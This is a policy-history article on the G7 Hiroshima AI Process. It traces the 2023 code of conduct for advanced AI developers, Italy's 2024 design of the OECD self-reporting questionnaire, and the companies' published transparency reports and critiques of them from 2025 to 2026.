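# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process under the Italian (2024) and Canadian (2025) presidencies

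## The G7 and what the Hiroshima AI Process had agreed by the end of 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the work on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) began at its summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. By the end of 2023, its members had agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. They had also promised to look for a way to monitor whether those organisations follow the code. Italy took over this work when it chaired the G7 in 2024. It led to a public questionnaire for companies, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has run since February 2025. Canada chaired the G7 in 2025,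 and the leaders shifted their attention that year towards getting businesses to use AI.

### How the G7 works

The G7 has no treaty or permanent secretariat and decides by consensus. The presidency rotates every January in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The EU does not hold the presidency. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*, the presidency sets the priorities for its year and decides how many ministerial meetings to hold and on which subjects.

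This arrangement is awkward for a project that takes several years, because a new host takes over each January with its own priorities and the G7 has no permanent staff to continue the previous year's work. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) states that the presiding country supplies the resources for the group's work and that the G7 has "no legal existence". Unfinished work continues if the next host wants it or if the members hand it to an organisation that has staff, as they did with the Hiroshima process and the OECD.

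The G7's main event each year is the leaders' summit. The leaders' chief negotiators, known as sherpas, prepare it. Ministers meet separately by subject, and working groups of officials meet throughout the year. The digital and technology ministers handled most of the work on AI in 2023.

A summit normally ends with a communiqué, a single text that all the leaders have agreed to. One determined member can keep a sentence out, so the wording tends towards what the most reluctant government will accept. A host that cannot get agreement can publish a chair's summary on its own authority. Leaders and ministers also issue joint statements on single subjects, including several of the main Hiroshima documents.

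None of these texts is law. G7 decisions are not legally binding, but they have considerable political effect because the members' combined weight leads other countries and international organisations to look to what they decide, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*. A government that breaks a G7 promise will have to explain itself to its six partners and the EU, but it will not end up in court. Non-binding agreements between states can still have some legal effects, as a paper for the United Nations International Law Commission points out. The Hiroshima documents offer little basis for such effects, since the G7 labelled its own code "voluntary guidance".

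The practical meaning of "politically binding" is harder to define. Researchers at the University of Toronto, who have graded G7 governments on keeping their promises since 1996, use a fairly strict test, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A sentence counts as a commitment only if the members bind themselves to a future action that an outsider could identify and measure. The verbs "commit", "agree" and "will" count, but "welcome" does not, and neither does "call on" when it is addressed to someone the G7 does not control.

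John Kirton of the same university's G7 Research Group reports that, by this kind of counting, the Hiroshima summit produced 653 commitments, six of them on AI. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts members' average compliance at 92% on AI, against 78% across all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The 92% is thin evidence because it rests on four commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. It also covers only governments, and it is harder to tell from outside whether companies follow a code that governments wrote for them.

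### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. In their communiqué of 20 May, they saw a need "to immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", which produces text, images and other content. They tasked the relevant ministers with setting up a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that Canada and France had promoted during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019. The mandate was for "discussions" by the end of the year and included no mention of a code of conduct.

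A plan for the code emerged within four months. When the G7 ministers met online on 7 September 2023, they had a report from the OECD and a list of ten possible principles for developers. In their statement that day, they described a code for developers as "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". The list had grown to eleven principles by 13 October, when the European Commission published it for comment as the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* and gave people a week to reply.

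One completed copy of that survey, from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2023), reproduces the draft's headings, which differ from the final ones in a few small ways. The eleventh principle in the draft was to implement "appropriate data input controls and audits". The final version, two weeks later, replaced "controls" with "measures", added protections for personal data and intellectual property, and removed the only mention of audits in the eleven headings. The principle on watermarking gained the words "where technically feasible".

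In the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023 the leaders welcomed the principles and the code, called on developers to commit to the code, and told ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. The ministers did so on 1 December. As the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 sets out, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts:

- The OECD's *Report towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, a stocktaking from the summer of 2023. Members' concerns included disinformation, transparency, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and safety; they hoped for gains in productivity, health care and climate policy.
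- The Guiding Principles, in two versions. The first has eleven principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. The second extends the same eleven to "all AI actors", including those who deploy or use the systems, so far as each principle is relevant to them, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and on sharing information about new risks.
- The Code of Conduct, which has the eleven principles for developers as its headings and one or more paragraphs of detail under each.
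- Project-based cooperation, mostly on disinformation. The G7 ministers wanted projects to evaluate ways of tracing where content came from and of labelling what AI had generated, and they backed an international competition for ideas, the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI.

The ministers called this "the first successful international framework" to combine principles and a code for advanced AI. It was too early to call it successful, because no developer had yet had to show what it was doing under the code.

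### What the Code of Conduct contains

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It applies to the most advanced systems, including foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Companies are the obvious audience, though universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it too. The eleven actions fall into these groups:

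| Subject | Actions | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reducing risk | 1, 2 | Test systems and reduce risks before and during release; afterwards keep looking for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, for example by rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
| Transparency | 3, 5 | Publish a report on each significant new release; adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy |
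| Incident reporting | 4 | Share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
| Security | 6 | Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, servers and data against intruders and insiders |
| Content provenance | 7 | Where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content |
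| Research and priorities | 8, 9 | Put research and money into reducing risks, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Standards | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them |
| Data protection | 11 | Manage the quality of training data; safeguard privacy, personal data and intellectual property, including copyright |

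Action 1 leaves developers some discretion over how they test their models, but they should use several methods, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both their own staff and independent outsiders should do the testing, in a secure environment and at several points in the system's life, especially before release. Developers should document the testing and try to keep their data, processes and decisions traceable.

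The action also lists seven risks to consider. One is that the model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others are offensive hacking, harm to health or safety (including interference with critical infrastructure), models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and breaches of the law, threats to democracy and human rights, and a chain of events that could affect a whole city.

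If the tests show that the model gives a novice real help with one step in making a biological weapon, the company should apply "appropriate" mitigation so that the system does not pose "unreasonable" risks. The company judges what is appropriate and what is unreasonable. It also chooses the tests and the outside testers, and no test result obliges it to hold the model back. The G7 is firmer in the preamble, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but under a voluntary code the company also decides which risks are substantial. Under action 3, the company should publish a transparency report for every release it considers significant, and the report should include "for example" the results of red-teaming.

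There is a reasonable defence of this latitude. Fixed thresholds would probably have dated fast, and the G7 called the code a "living document" that it would review as the technology changed. A more exact text might well have lost European or American support, because the members had very different rules at home. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents the code as an international complement to the AI Act, the binding EU law that was then still under negotiation. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the American AI developer Inflection, praises the code for extending beyond the United States the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House in July 2023.

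The drawback is that a company's claim to follow the code conveys very little by itself. One company could mean months of outside testing and another a few days of work by its own staff, and both could be sincere. In its survey response, EY had asked for definitions of "advanced AI system", "risk-based approach", "incident" and "audit". The final code has something like a definition only for the first, and it is circular, since it describes advanced AI systems as "the most advanced AI systems". With this much left to developers, the code's usefulness depended a good deal on whether anyone would check what they did.

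### The promise of monitoring

In the preamble to the code, the G7 members "commit to develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable" for carrying out the actions.

By the Toronto researchers' test, this looks like a genuine commitment, unlike "welcome" and "call on", the verbs the leaders used for the code itself on 30 October. But the G7 committed only to developing proposals, so it could keep its word by writing and discussing a proposal without acting on it. The next sentence is weaker still: the members encourage organisations to support effective monitoring mechanisms, "which we may explore to develop".

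The G7 had not settled who would do the monitoring. The Commission's October survey offered four options, and respondents could choose more than one: an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment, or no monitoring at all. EY favoured a mixture of self-assessment and outside assessment, with independent verification for some of the riskiest systems. National authorities would lead, perhaps with an international body to coordinate them. EY sells assurance services, so it had an interest in that answer, but that does not invalidate the argument that unchecked principles lack credibility. The G7 members reportedly disagreed, with the EU wanting a mechanism to publicly name companies that did not comply and the United States, then under the Biden administration, firmly opposing oversight of companies' progress.

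In December the ministers planned a website with updates on policy in "relevant countries" and a list of the organisations that commit to the code. They left open whether those organisations would have to publish anything about their own practice, whether they would use a common format so that readers could compare organisations, and whether anybody would check what they published.

The 2023 texts set no consequences for failing to comply. They contain no complaints procedure and no rule for removing a company from the list, and the members never settled to whom organisations should be "accountable". The questionnaire that came out of the promise did not appear for another 14 months. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls it a direct outcome of the process.

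### The work plan for Italy

The ministers attached a work plan to their December framework, which mostly listed tasks for the Italian presidency. They would seek support for the principles and the code from governments outside the G7, press developers to commit to the code, and develop the proposal on monitoring. They would also continue the joint projects on disinformation and transparency with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The ministers encouraged the OECD to take account of the Hiroshima documents in its work on trustworthy AI and risk management.

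The wording on monitoring had changed slightly since October. The members now committed to consulting "the OECD and other stakeholders", and the sentence no longer mentioned GPAI. The change may have been purely editorial, but the OECD later built the questionnaire.

The G7 leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan in their statement of 6 December 2023. The plan set no deadline for the monitoring proposal, placing it only "under Italy's G7 presidency next year". When the ministers first met under Italian chairmanship, in Verona and Trento in March 2024, the G7 (2024) declaration committed them to take the framework forward "in accordance with the workplan".

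## Italy's presidency in 2024: designing and testing a way to monitor the code

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024. According to IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, responsibility for the Hiroshima process formally passed to the Italian government on 22 January. Eleven months later, Italy announced that the members had agreed on a questionnaire for developers. By then they had also decided that "monitoring" would mean companies publicly describing their own conduct, without audits.

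### The Trento declaration

The industry and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. In an annex to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they set out three actions for the Hiroshima process:

- spread the principles and the code among more countries and organisations, including developing countries;
- "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations that commit to the code apply it;
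- continue the joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on disinformation and transparency, including the Global Challenge.

The second action goes further than the 2023 texts, in which the members promised only to develop proposals. The ministers also said that monitoring was for accountability and for understanding "the impact and effectiveness" of the code. The latter is a demanding aim because it requires some idea of what developers would have done without the code. However, the ministers only "welcome" the three actions, and the Toronto researchers do not count that verb as a commitment.

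The ministers did not say what kind of tool they wanted, and at least two groups proposed something stricter than a questionnaire. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published one of these proposals soon after the Trento meeting, with funding from the Japanese government. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* argues that the eleven actions were too vague for developers to implement and that the G7 should turn them into tasks that someone could monitor and enforce.

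The reward CSIS had in mind for companies was a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a developer that could show it followed a more detailed G7 code would count as following the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament had told CSIS researchers that they would support this. For this to have a chance, the G7 needed to finish the detailed version by February 2025, but it kept the code as it was, and the EU produced a separate code of practice. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks and ways to manage them.

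The G7 did follow another of CSIS's recommendations, to develop the monitoring through the OECD. The argument was mostly practical, because the OECD has permanent staff and long experience of monitoring and evaluation. Japan also chaired the OECD's ministerial council in 2024, so it could stay closely involved in the Hiroshima process, which it had started.

The other proposal came in May from Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a brief for Think7, the network of think tanks that advises the G7. They wanted the G7 to push for technical standards that would give the code precise content. For action 1, a standard could specify the types of risk to assess, the test methods, the documents to keep and the way to judge the results. Inspectors and certifiers could then check a company against it. Daniele Gerundino had an interest in the proposal,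 since he works at Italy's national standards body, which the brief names as available to run the secretariat. He and his colleagues admit that standards bodies find it hard to keep up with AI. Still, their proposal addresses a real problem, because auditors need a more exact criterion than "appropriate" measures.

### The Friends Group

Spreading the code among governments was much easier than monitoring companies. On 2 May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) lists 49 founding countries and regions: the seven G7 countries, the EU and 41 others. The EU and its 27 member states made up more than half of the group, which had no African members at its launch.

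Kenya and Nigeria joined before the end of May. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also records Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam as new members in 2024, which brought the total to 55. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries plus the EU, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). That list included India but not China or Brazil. The total had reached 66 by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

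Governments that join the Friends Group "support the spirit" of the process but take on no obligation to make companies follow the code or report on it. The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo in March 2026 is also voluntary. It consists mostly of workshops, training, information-sharing and studies of how the Hiroshima documents fit with other frameworks. Of the group's 66 members, 34 took part in the meeting. Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which Japan launched in February 2025 and which had 38 members by the Tokyo meeting. Contributors to the plan include Google, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea.

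The group's growth is therefore good evidence that many governments find the code acceptable, though only weak evidence that anyone follows it. The group may be most useful for continuity, because Japan has kept convening the members since its own G7 presidency ended, giving the process a forum that does not depend on each new host's priorities.

### What the leaders promised in Apulia

By the time the leaders met in Apulia, in southern Italy, in June 2024, the open-ended "tools and mechanisms" of Trento had become a "reporting framework". In their communiqué of 14 June, the leaders welcomed the ministers' work on it and said they looked forward to a pilot before the ministers met again in October.

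They also promised to "work towards developing a brand" for organisations that voluntarily take part in the reporting framework and implement it. The framework is a questionnaire, so an organisation with the brand would not necessarily be implementing the code, though a customer who saw the label on a company's website could easily assume that it was.

Much of the rest of the passage on AI governance is about differences between national rules. The leaders promised to improve "interoperability", which roughly means that a company could use the same work to meet several countries' requirements. In the same sentence, they acknowledged that "approaches and policy instruments may vary across G7 members". *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes wide differences that summer. The EU had just published its binding AI Act, and Canada's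 government had proposed a law that would also apply across industries. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. American legislators alone had introduced more than 105 draft bills on AI by August. Habuka and Socol de la Osa nevertheless find the code highly compatible with the members' frameworks, which is plausible, though the code is general enough to be compatible with many other laws too.

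The leaders also committed to a risk-based approach to governance, in which the demands on an AI system depend on how much harm it could do. They would consult one another regularly as their rules developed, and have their national AI institutes and offices coordinate more closely to work towards a shared understanding of risk management and to advance international standards.

In *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, a commentary for the G7 Research Group published on the day of the communiqué, Rapson (2024) described the binding language of the Hiroshima framework as relatively weak and noted that members had committed no specific funds to safety research. She considered transparency reporting one of the framework's most concrete parts. She advised the leaders to name the organisations that would do the work and to commit specific sums. They named the OECD and GPAI, but the AI section of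 the communiqué contains no funding figure.

Italy's AI agenda also went beyond the code. The leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work, and welcomed a toolkit for governments that use AI in public services, which the OECD and UNESCO helped to prepare. Italy set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development with the United Nations Development Programme, after choosing Africa as its focus for such partnerships. In Trento, the ministers had also endorsed a report on AI adoption by small firms, the theme Canada would put at the centre of its 2025 presidency.

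### The OECD pilot

The OECD ran a pilot of the draft questionnaire from 19 July to 6 September 2024. In its announcement, the OECD (2024) called the pilot a "critical first step towards establishing a robust monitoring mechanism" and said that leading AI developers across the G7 countries had contributed to the design. The Italian presidency later credited academia, civil society and research institutes as well.

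The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) has 53 numbered questions, arranged under the code's 11 actions. Nine of them fall under Action 1, on testing and reducing risk. Some questions have boxes to tick, but most call for a written answer, sometimes to explain a "yes". After each action, respondents could add links to public documents and comment on the questions. They had to complete the whole form in one session and leave out anything confidential.

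The questions vary in how much they could reveal. One is about the limitations of the company's quantitative tests, and an honest answer would be useful to outsiders. Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the company's testing informs what it does about the risks it finds, and a developer seems very unlikely to answer "no". The form also includes a question about how each company defines or classifies "unreasonable risks", a term that the code leaves open. The answers can show how companies differ, but each company still chooses its own definition.

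Almost all the questions concern procedures. A company has to say how it tests its models but does not have to provide the results, though it may link to any it has already published. No question covers what the company changed because of the code. The form was therefore poorly suited to the second purpose the ministers had set in Trento, finding out whether the code has any effect.

Twenty organisations responded, from five G7 countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan) and five other countries (Switzerland, Spain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Israel). None was from France or from Italy, which held the presidency. *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*, the G7 Italian Presidency's report on the findings, does not name the organisations. They included large technology companies and start-ups, but also universities,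 research institutes and consultancies that work on AI compliance and auditing. So fewer than twenty of the respondents, perhaps far fewer, build advanced AI.

Respondents praised the draft for its broad coverage and its close fit with the code, and several thought it could become an international mechanism for AI reporting. Their requests for changes were more specific:

| Request | Organisations, out of 20 |
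|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 |
| Allow better formatting, such as bullet points and links | 13 |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 |
| Explain key terms, such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents" | 9 |
| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 |
| Clarify how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 |

Most of this feedback is about the burden of filling in the form. The request for definitions is more substantial, and EY had asked for much the same in October 2023. The other voluntary schemes included the 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers had signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. A company that had joined all of them had several overlapping sets of promises to keep. The summary includes no request for outside checks on the answers, even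 though some respondents worked in auditing.

Four of the six organisations that asked how the OECD would use their answers were worried about the disclosure of confidential or commercially sensitive information. Publication was still undecided during the pilot, and the last item on the form asked for views on it. Participants suggested different levels of disclosure, such as full publication or aggregate results only. The G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants could be candid, but the presidency expected answers to the final version to be public. The decision on publication was probably the most important one to come out of the pilot, because outsiders could not have compared companies from aggregate results alone.

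### From Cernobbio to the final text

The members saw the results on 18 September, and the digital ministers discussed them in Cernobbio on 15 October. In their joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), the ministers aimed to "advance" the framework by the end of the year. The OECD's goal in July had been slightly more ambitious: it hoped to launch a final version in 2024. The ministers also looked forward to "continuing to work towards developing a brand", on which there had been little progress since the leaders addressed it in June.

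The same day, the G7 Italian Presidency published a more practical list of next steps in its *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD would help to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten it where they overlapped, build an online interface and propose a brand. These steps fairly directly address complaints raised in the pilot about length and duplication.

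Industry groups from the G7 countries pressed for a large role in what came next at the Cernobbio meeting. Tech7 (2024), which represents technology companies, called "co-design" with industry the only way to achieve effective AI governance and wanted adoption of the code to remain voluntary. It also asked for common definitions of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and a shared understanding of risk thresholds and evaluation. Agreement on thresholds would have made the code easier to enforce, so not all of the industry's requests would have weakened the scheme.

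Italy announced on 23 December that the members had finished the framework, meeting the aim set in Cernobbio to do so by the end of the year. In *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024), the G7 Italian Presidency promised an online version for early 2025, which the OECD opened in February. The announcement does not mention the brand, but it existed by June 2025, with a cherry blossom for Japan and an olive tree for Italy.

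### Why self-reporting, and what it leaves out

None of the year's three main G7 texts explains why monitoring should take the form of a questionnaire. Much of the reason seems to be the reported split between the EU and the United States in 2023 over naming companies that fell short. A public questionnaire gave the EU some transparency without giving anyone authority over American companies.

The best argument for this compromise is that it encouraged participation. The code is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the prospect of an audit could stay away. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) argues for a much stronger scheme, but acknowledges that no other transparency initiative had the same structure and support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers. An audit scheme without those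 developers would have missed many of the systems the code was written for.

Differing national laws also made an audit difficult. The members would have had to agree on what counts as a pass, who may inspect a company and what happens to one that fails, at a time when some had binding rules and others did not. A questionnaire avoided all three problems. The OECD also expected a common format to make public information easier to compare and to spare companies from reporting the same things separately in each country. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* adds that the published reports should help to spread good practice.

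The main objection is that a company can satisfy the scheme without following the code. Da Mota and colleagues point out that the framework has no evaluation process, so an organisation that completes the questionnaire receives the brand even if it gives wrong facts or manages risk poorly. The scheme's website does say that the brand is not an endorsement. Da Mota and colleagues propose that governments make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council drawn from several sectors review the answers.

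The record of the White House commitments lends some support to this objection. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on their promises to the US government and concludes that voluntary commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification. The companies averaged 64% on public reporting but only 34% on third-party reporting, which includes rewards for outsiders who find flaws. They also did particularly badly on the security of model weights. The Hiroshima code covers all three subjects, and there is no obvious reason companies would keep similar promises more faithfully because the G7 asked for them.

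The emphasis on procedures has also proved hard to change. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that even the revised framework of May 2026 contains no questions about which AI risks companies face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company can therefore describe its process for managing risks without naming any of them.

On balance, self-reporting was a defensible place to start, and quite possibly the only one that all the members would have accepted in 2024. But the word "monitoring" overstates what the scheme did. The members could have kept it voluntary and still appointed someone to read the answers critically and publish an assessment, much as da Mota and colleagues later suggested. That would not have required agreement on sanctions or access to company premises. Without such a reviewer, checking was left to any researchers, journalists or customers who chose to read the reports.

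## Company reporting under the code, 2025 to 2026

The OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, with 13 companies pledging to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. It asked for the first reports by 15 April. All 13 companies submitted reports, twelve in April and Amazon at the end of October. Many smaller organisations have joined since, but Meta and xAI have not. Outside researchers have found the published reports hard to compare and verify.

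### How the scheme works

An organisation may report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, according to the OECD. Membership of the Friends Group is not enough. Companies in as many as 13 of its countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, cannot take part, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

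An organisation can report under the code without building advanced AI in any ordinary sense, because the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system covers more or less any machine that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. A South Korean preparatory school and a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees were among the first to report.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven parts:

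| Part | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests its systems and uses outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Safeguards, training data, privacy, copyright, protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Published documentation, test results, sources of training data |
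| Governance and incident management | 8 | Internal policies, staff training, records of incidents and sharing of information about them |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labels and watermarks |
| Research and investment | 4 | Safety research; work on social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Beneficial uses of AI, digital literacy, the UN's development goals |

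The organisation must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for supporting information privately, and it publishes the report in full under the organisation's name. The organisation must report again at least every 12 months. These rules stayed the same in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

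When an organisation commits to the code and completes the questionnaire, the OECD publishes the organisation's name, logo and report under the brand on its website. The OECD states that the listing does not certify compliance with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the annual update, ignores a request for a further submission, is ineligible, gives false information or contradicts its own report in practice. This power goes further, on paper, than the 2023 texts. But OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would have to notice a false one, and the published rules still include no complaints procedure.

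### Which pilot complaints version 1.0 answered

The most common complaint in the 2024 pilot was repetition. The OECD cut the draft's 53 questions to 39 and arranged them by theme instead of under the code's 11 actions. The reduction is partly cosmetic, because some questions now contain several others. One on information security has five sub-questions, from how the company protects its model weights to whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Some repetition also remained. Bogen and colleagues found organisations referring back to their own earlier answers in about a third of the first 24 reports.

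The OECD improved formatting and disclosure. Companies could use bullet points and links, and many did. Companies that had worried about how the OECD would share their answers now knew that it would publish everything.

Respondents had also wanted word limits, examples and explanations of key terms, but version 1.0 mostly lacked them. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report and heard much the same complaints. Many interviewees found the intent of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give, or whether to write about particular models or the whole company.

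Pilot respondents had also asked the OECD to align the form with other voluntary schemes. The OECD describes version 1.0 as aligned with several risk management systems. Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues they could mostly reorganise information they had already published. Others had to gather new material, and several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate the departments involved.

### The first round and the OECD's analysis

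The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, added a twentieth in May. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys followed between October and December, which brought the first round to 25.

The OECD has given two figures for how many of these reports it analysed. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) draws on 20 submissions, whereas the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the number at 25. The figure of 20 must be right, because the analysis came out on 25 September 2025, before the OECD had published the last five reports, including Amazon's. The analysis must therefore have covered the original 19 reports and the one from TELUS Digital.

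Perset and Fialho Esposito synthesised what the organisations had written about themselves. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises their main findings:

- **Risk assessment:** Organisations combine measurements with expert judgement, and many use red-teaming and AI-assisted tests. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and have more advanced methods of evaluation.
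- **Governance:** Companies are building AI oversight into their existing structures, with dedicated teams, specialised committees and supervision by the board.
- **Incidents:** They have response plans, work with others in the industry and have become more willing to share lessons from failures.
- **Content provenance:** Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, through their policies or the design of their products. Few beyond some large firms use technical tools such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures.

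The finding on provenance is probably the most reliable of these, because a company with a working watermark would have had good reason to mention it. The OECD's claims that investment in AI safety is "growing" and that there is "a cultural shift" towards transparency are weaker, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare with. The 20 organisations volunteered, so they may well be more open than the rest of the industry. The OECD calls the findings preliminary and acknowledges that the variety of participants sometimes limits comparison.

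### Two answers to one question

The questionnaire begins with how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company scores its models' capabilities in several categories of risk. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can release it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The company also uses likelihood and impact to classify risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. Unacceptable risks exceed its tolerance and call for redesign, escalation or avoidance. The report lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias, misuse by third parties, and help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

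In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a collection of pages on its safety practices. It answers most of the other questions in the same way.

OpenAI's answer describes capability levels with consequences attached, but Anthropic's doesn't explain how the company classifies risk. Anthropic's system isn't necessarily weaker, since the details may be in the hub it refers to. But Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so a reader who looks there in late 2026 may not find what the company had published in April 2025.

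OpenAI's answer also has an important gap. The company does not state how much risk it tolerates, so readers cannot tell whether it would reject a risk that Anthropic would accept. They would need roughly this information to understand what either company considers "unreasonable".

Some other answers are easy to compare but not very informative. For example, both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Specific facts that an outsider could try to confirm are more useful. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, probed its GPT-4o model before release. Anthropic reports that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

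### Criticisms and replies

Bogen and colleagues found similar unevenness across the 24 reports that the OECD had published by late November 2025. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. By their count, the reports range from 9 pages for a small German consultancy to 60 for Microsoft, with 10 for Anthropic, 28 for Google and 30 for OpenAI. Length is a poor guide to quality, but Bogen and colleagues noticed that some well-staffed companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on links to their own documents.

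The reviewers' more serious criticism is that the answers are difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help readers judge whether these work. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many of its questions amount to "Does your organization do X?" and invite general answers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one of the authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by publication, but if those ties affected the criticism, they more likely softened it.

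Some participants defended the form's broad terms to Ema and colleagues, saying these let very different organisations take part and left room for new developments such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Companies also write their reports for different readers, some mainly for governments and others for business customers or the general public. A format that suits an engineer may be of little use to a consumer.

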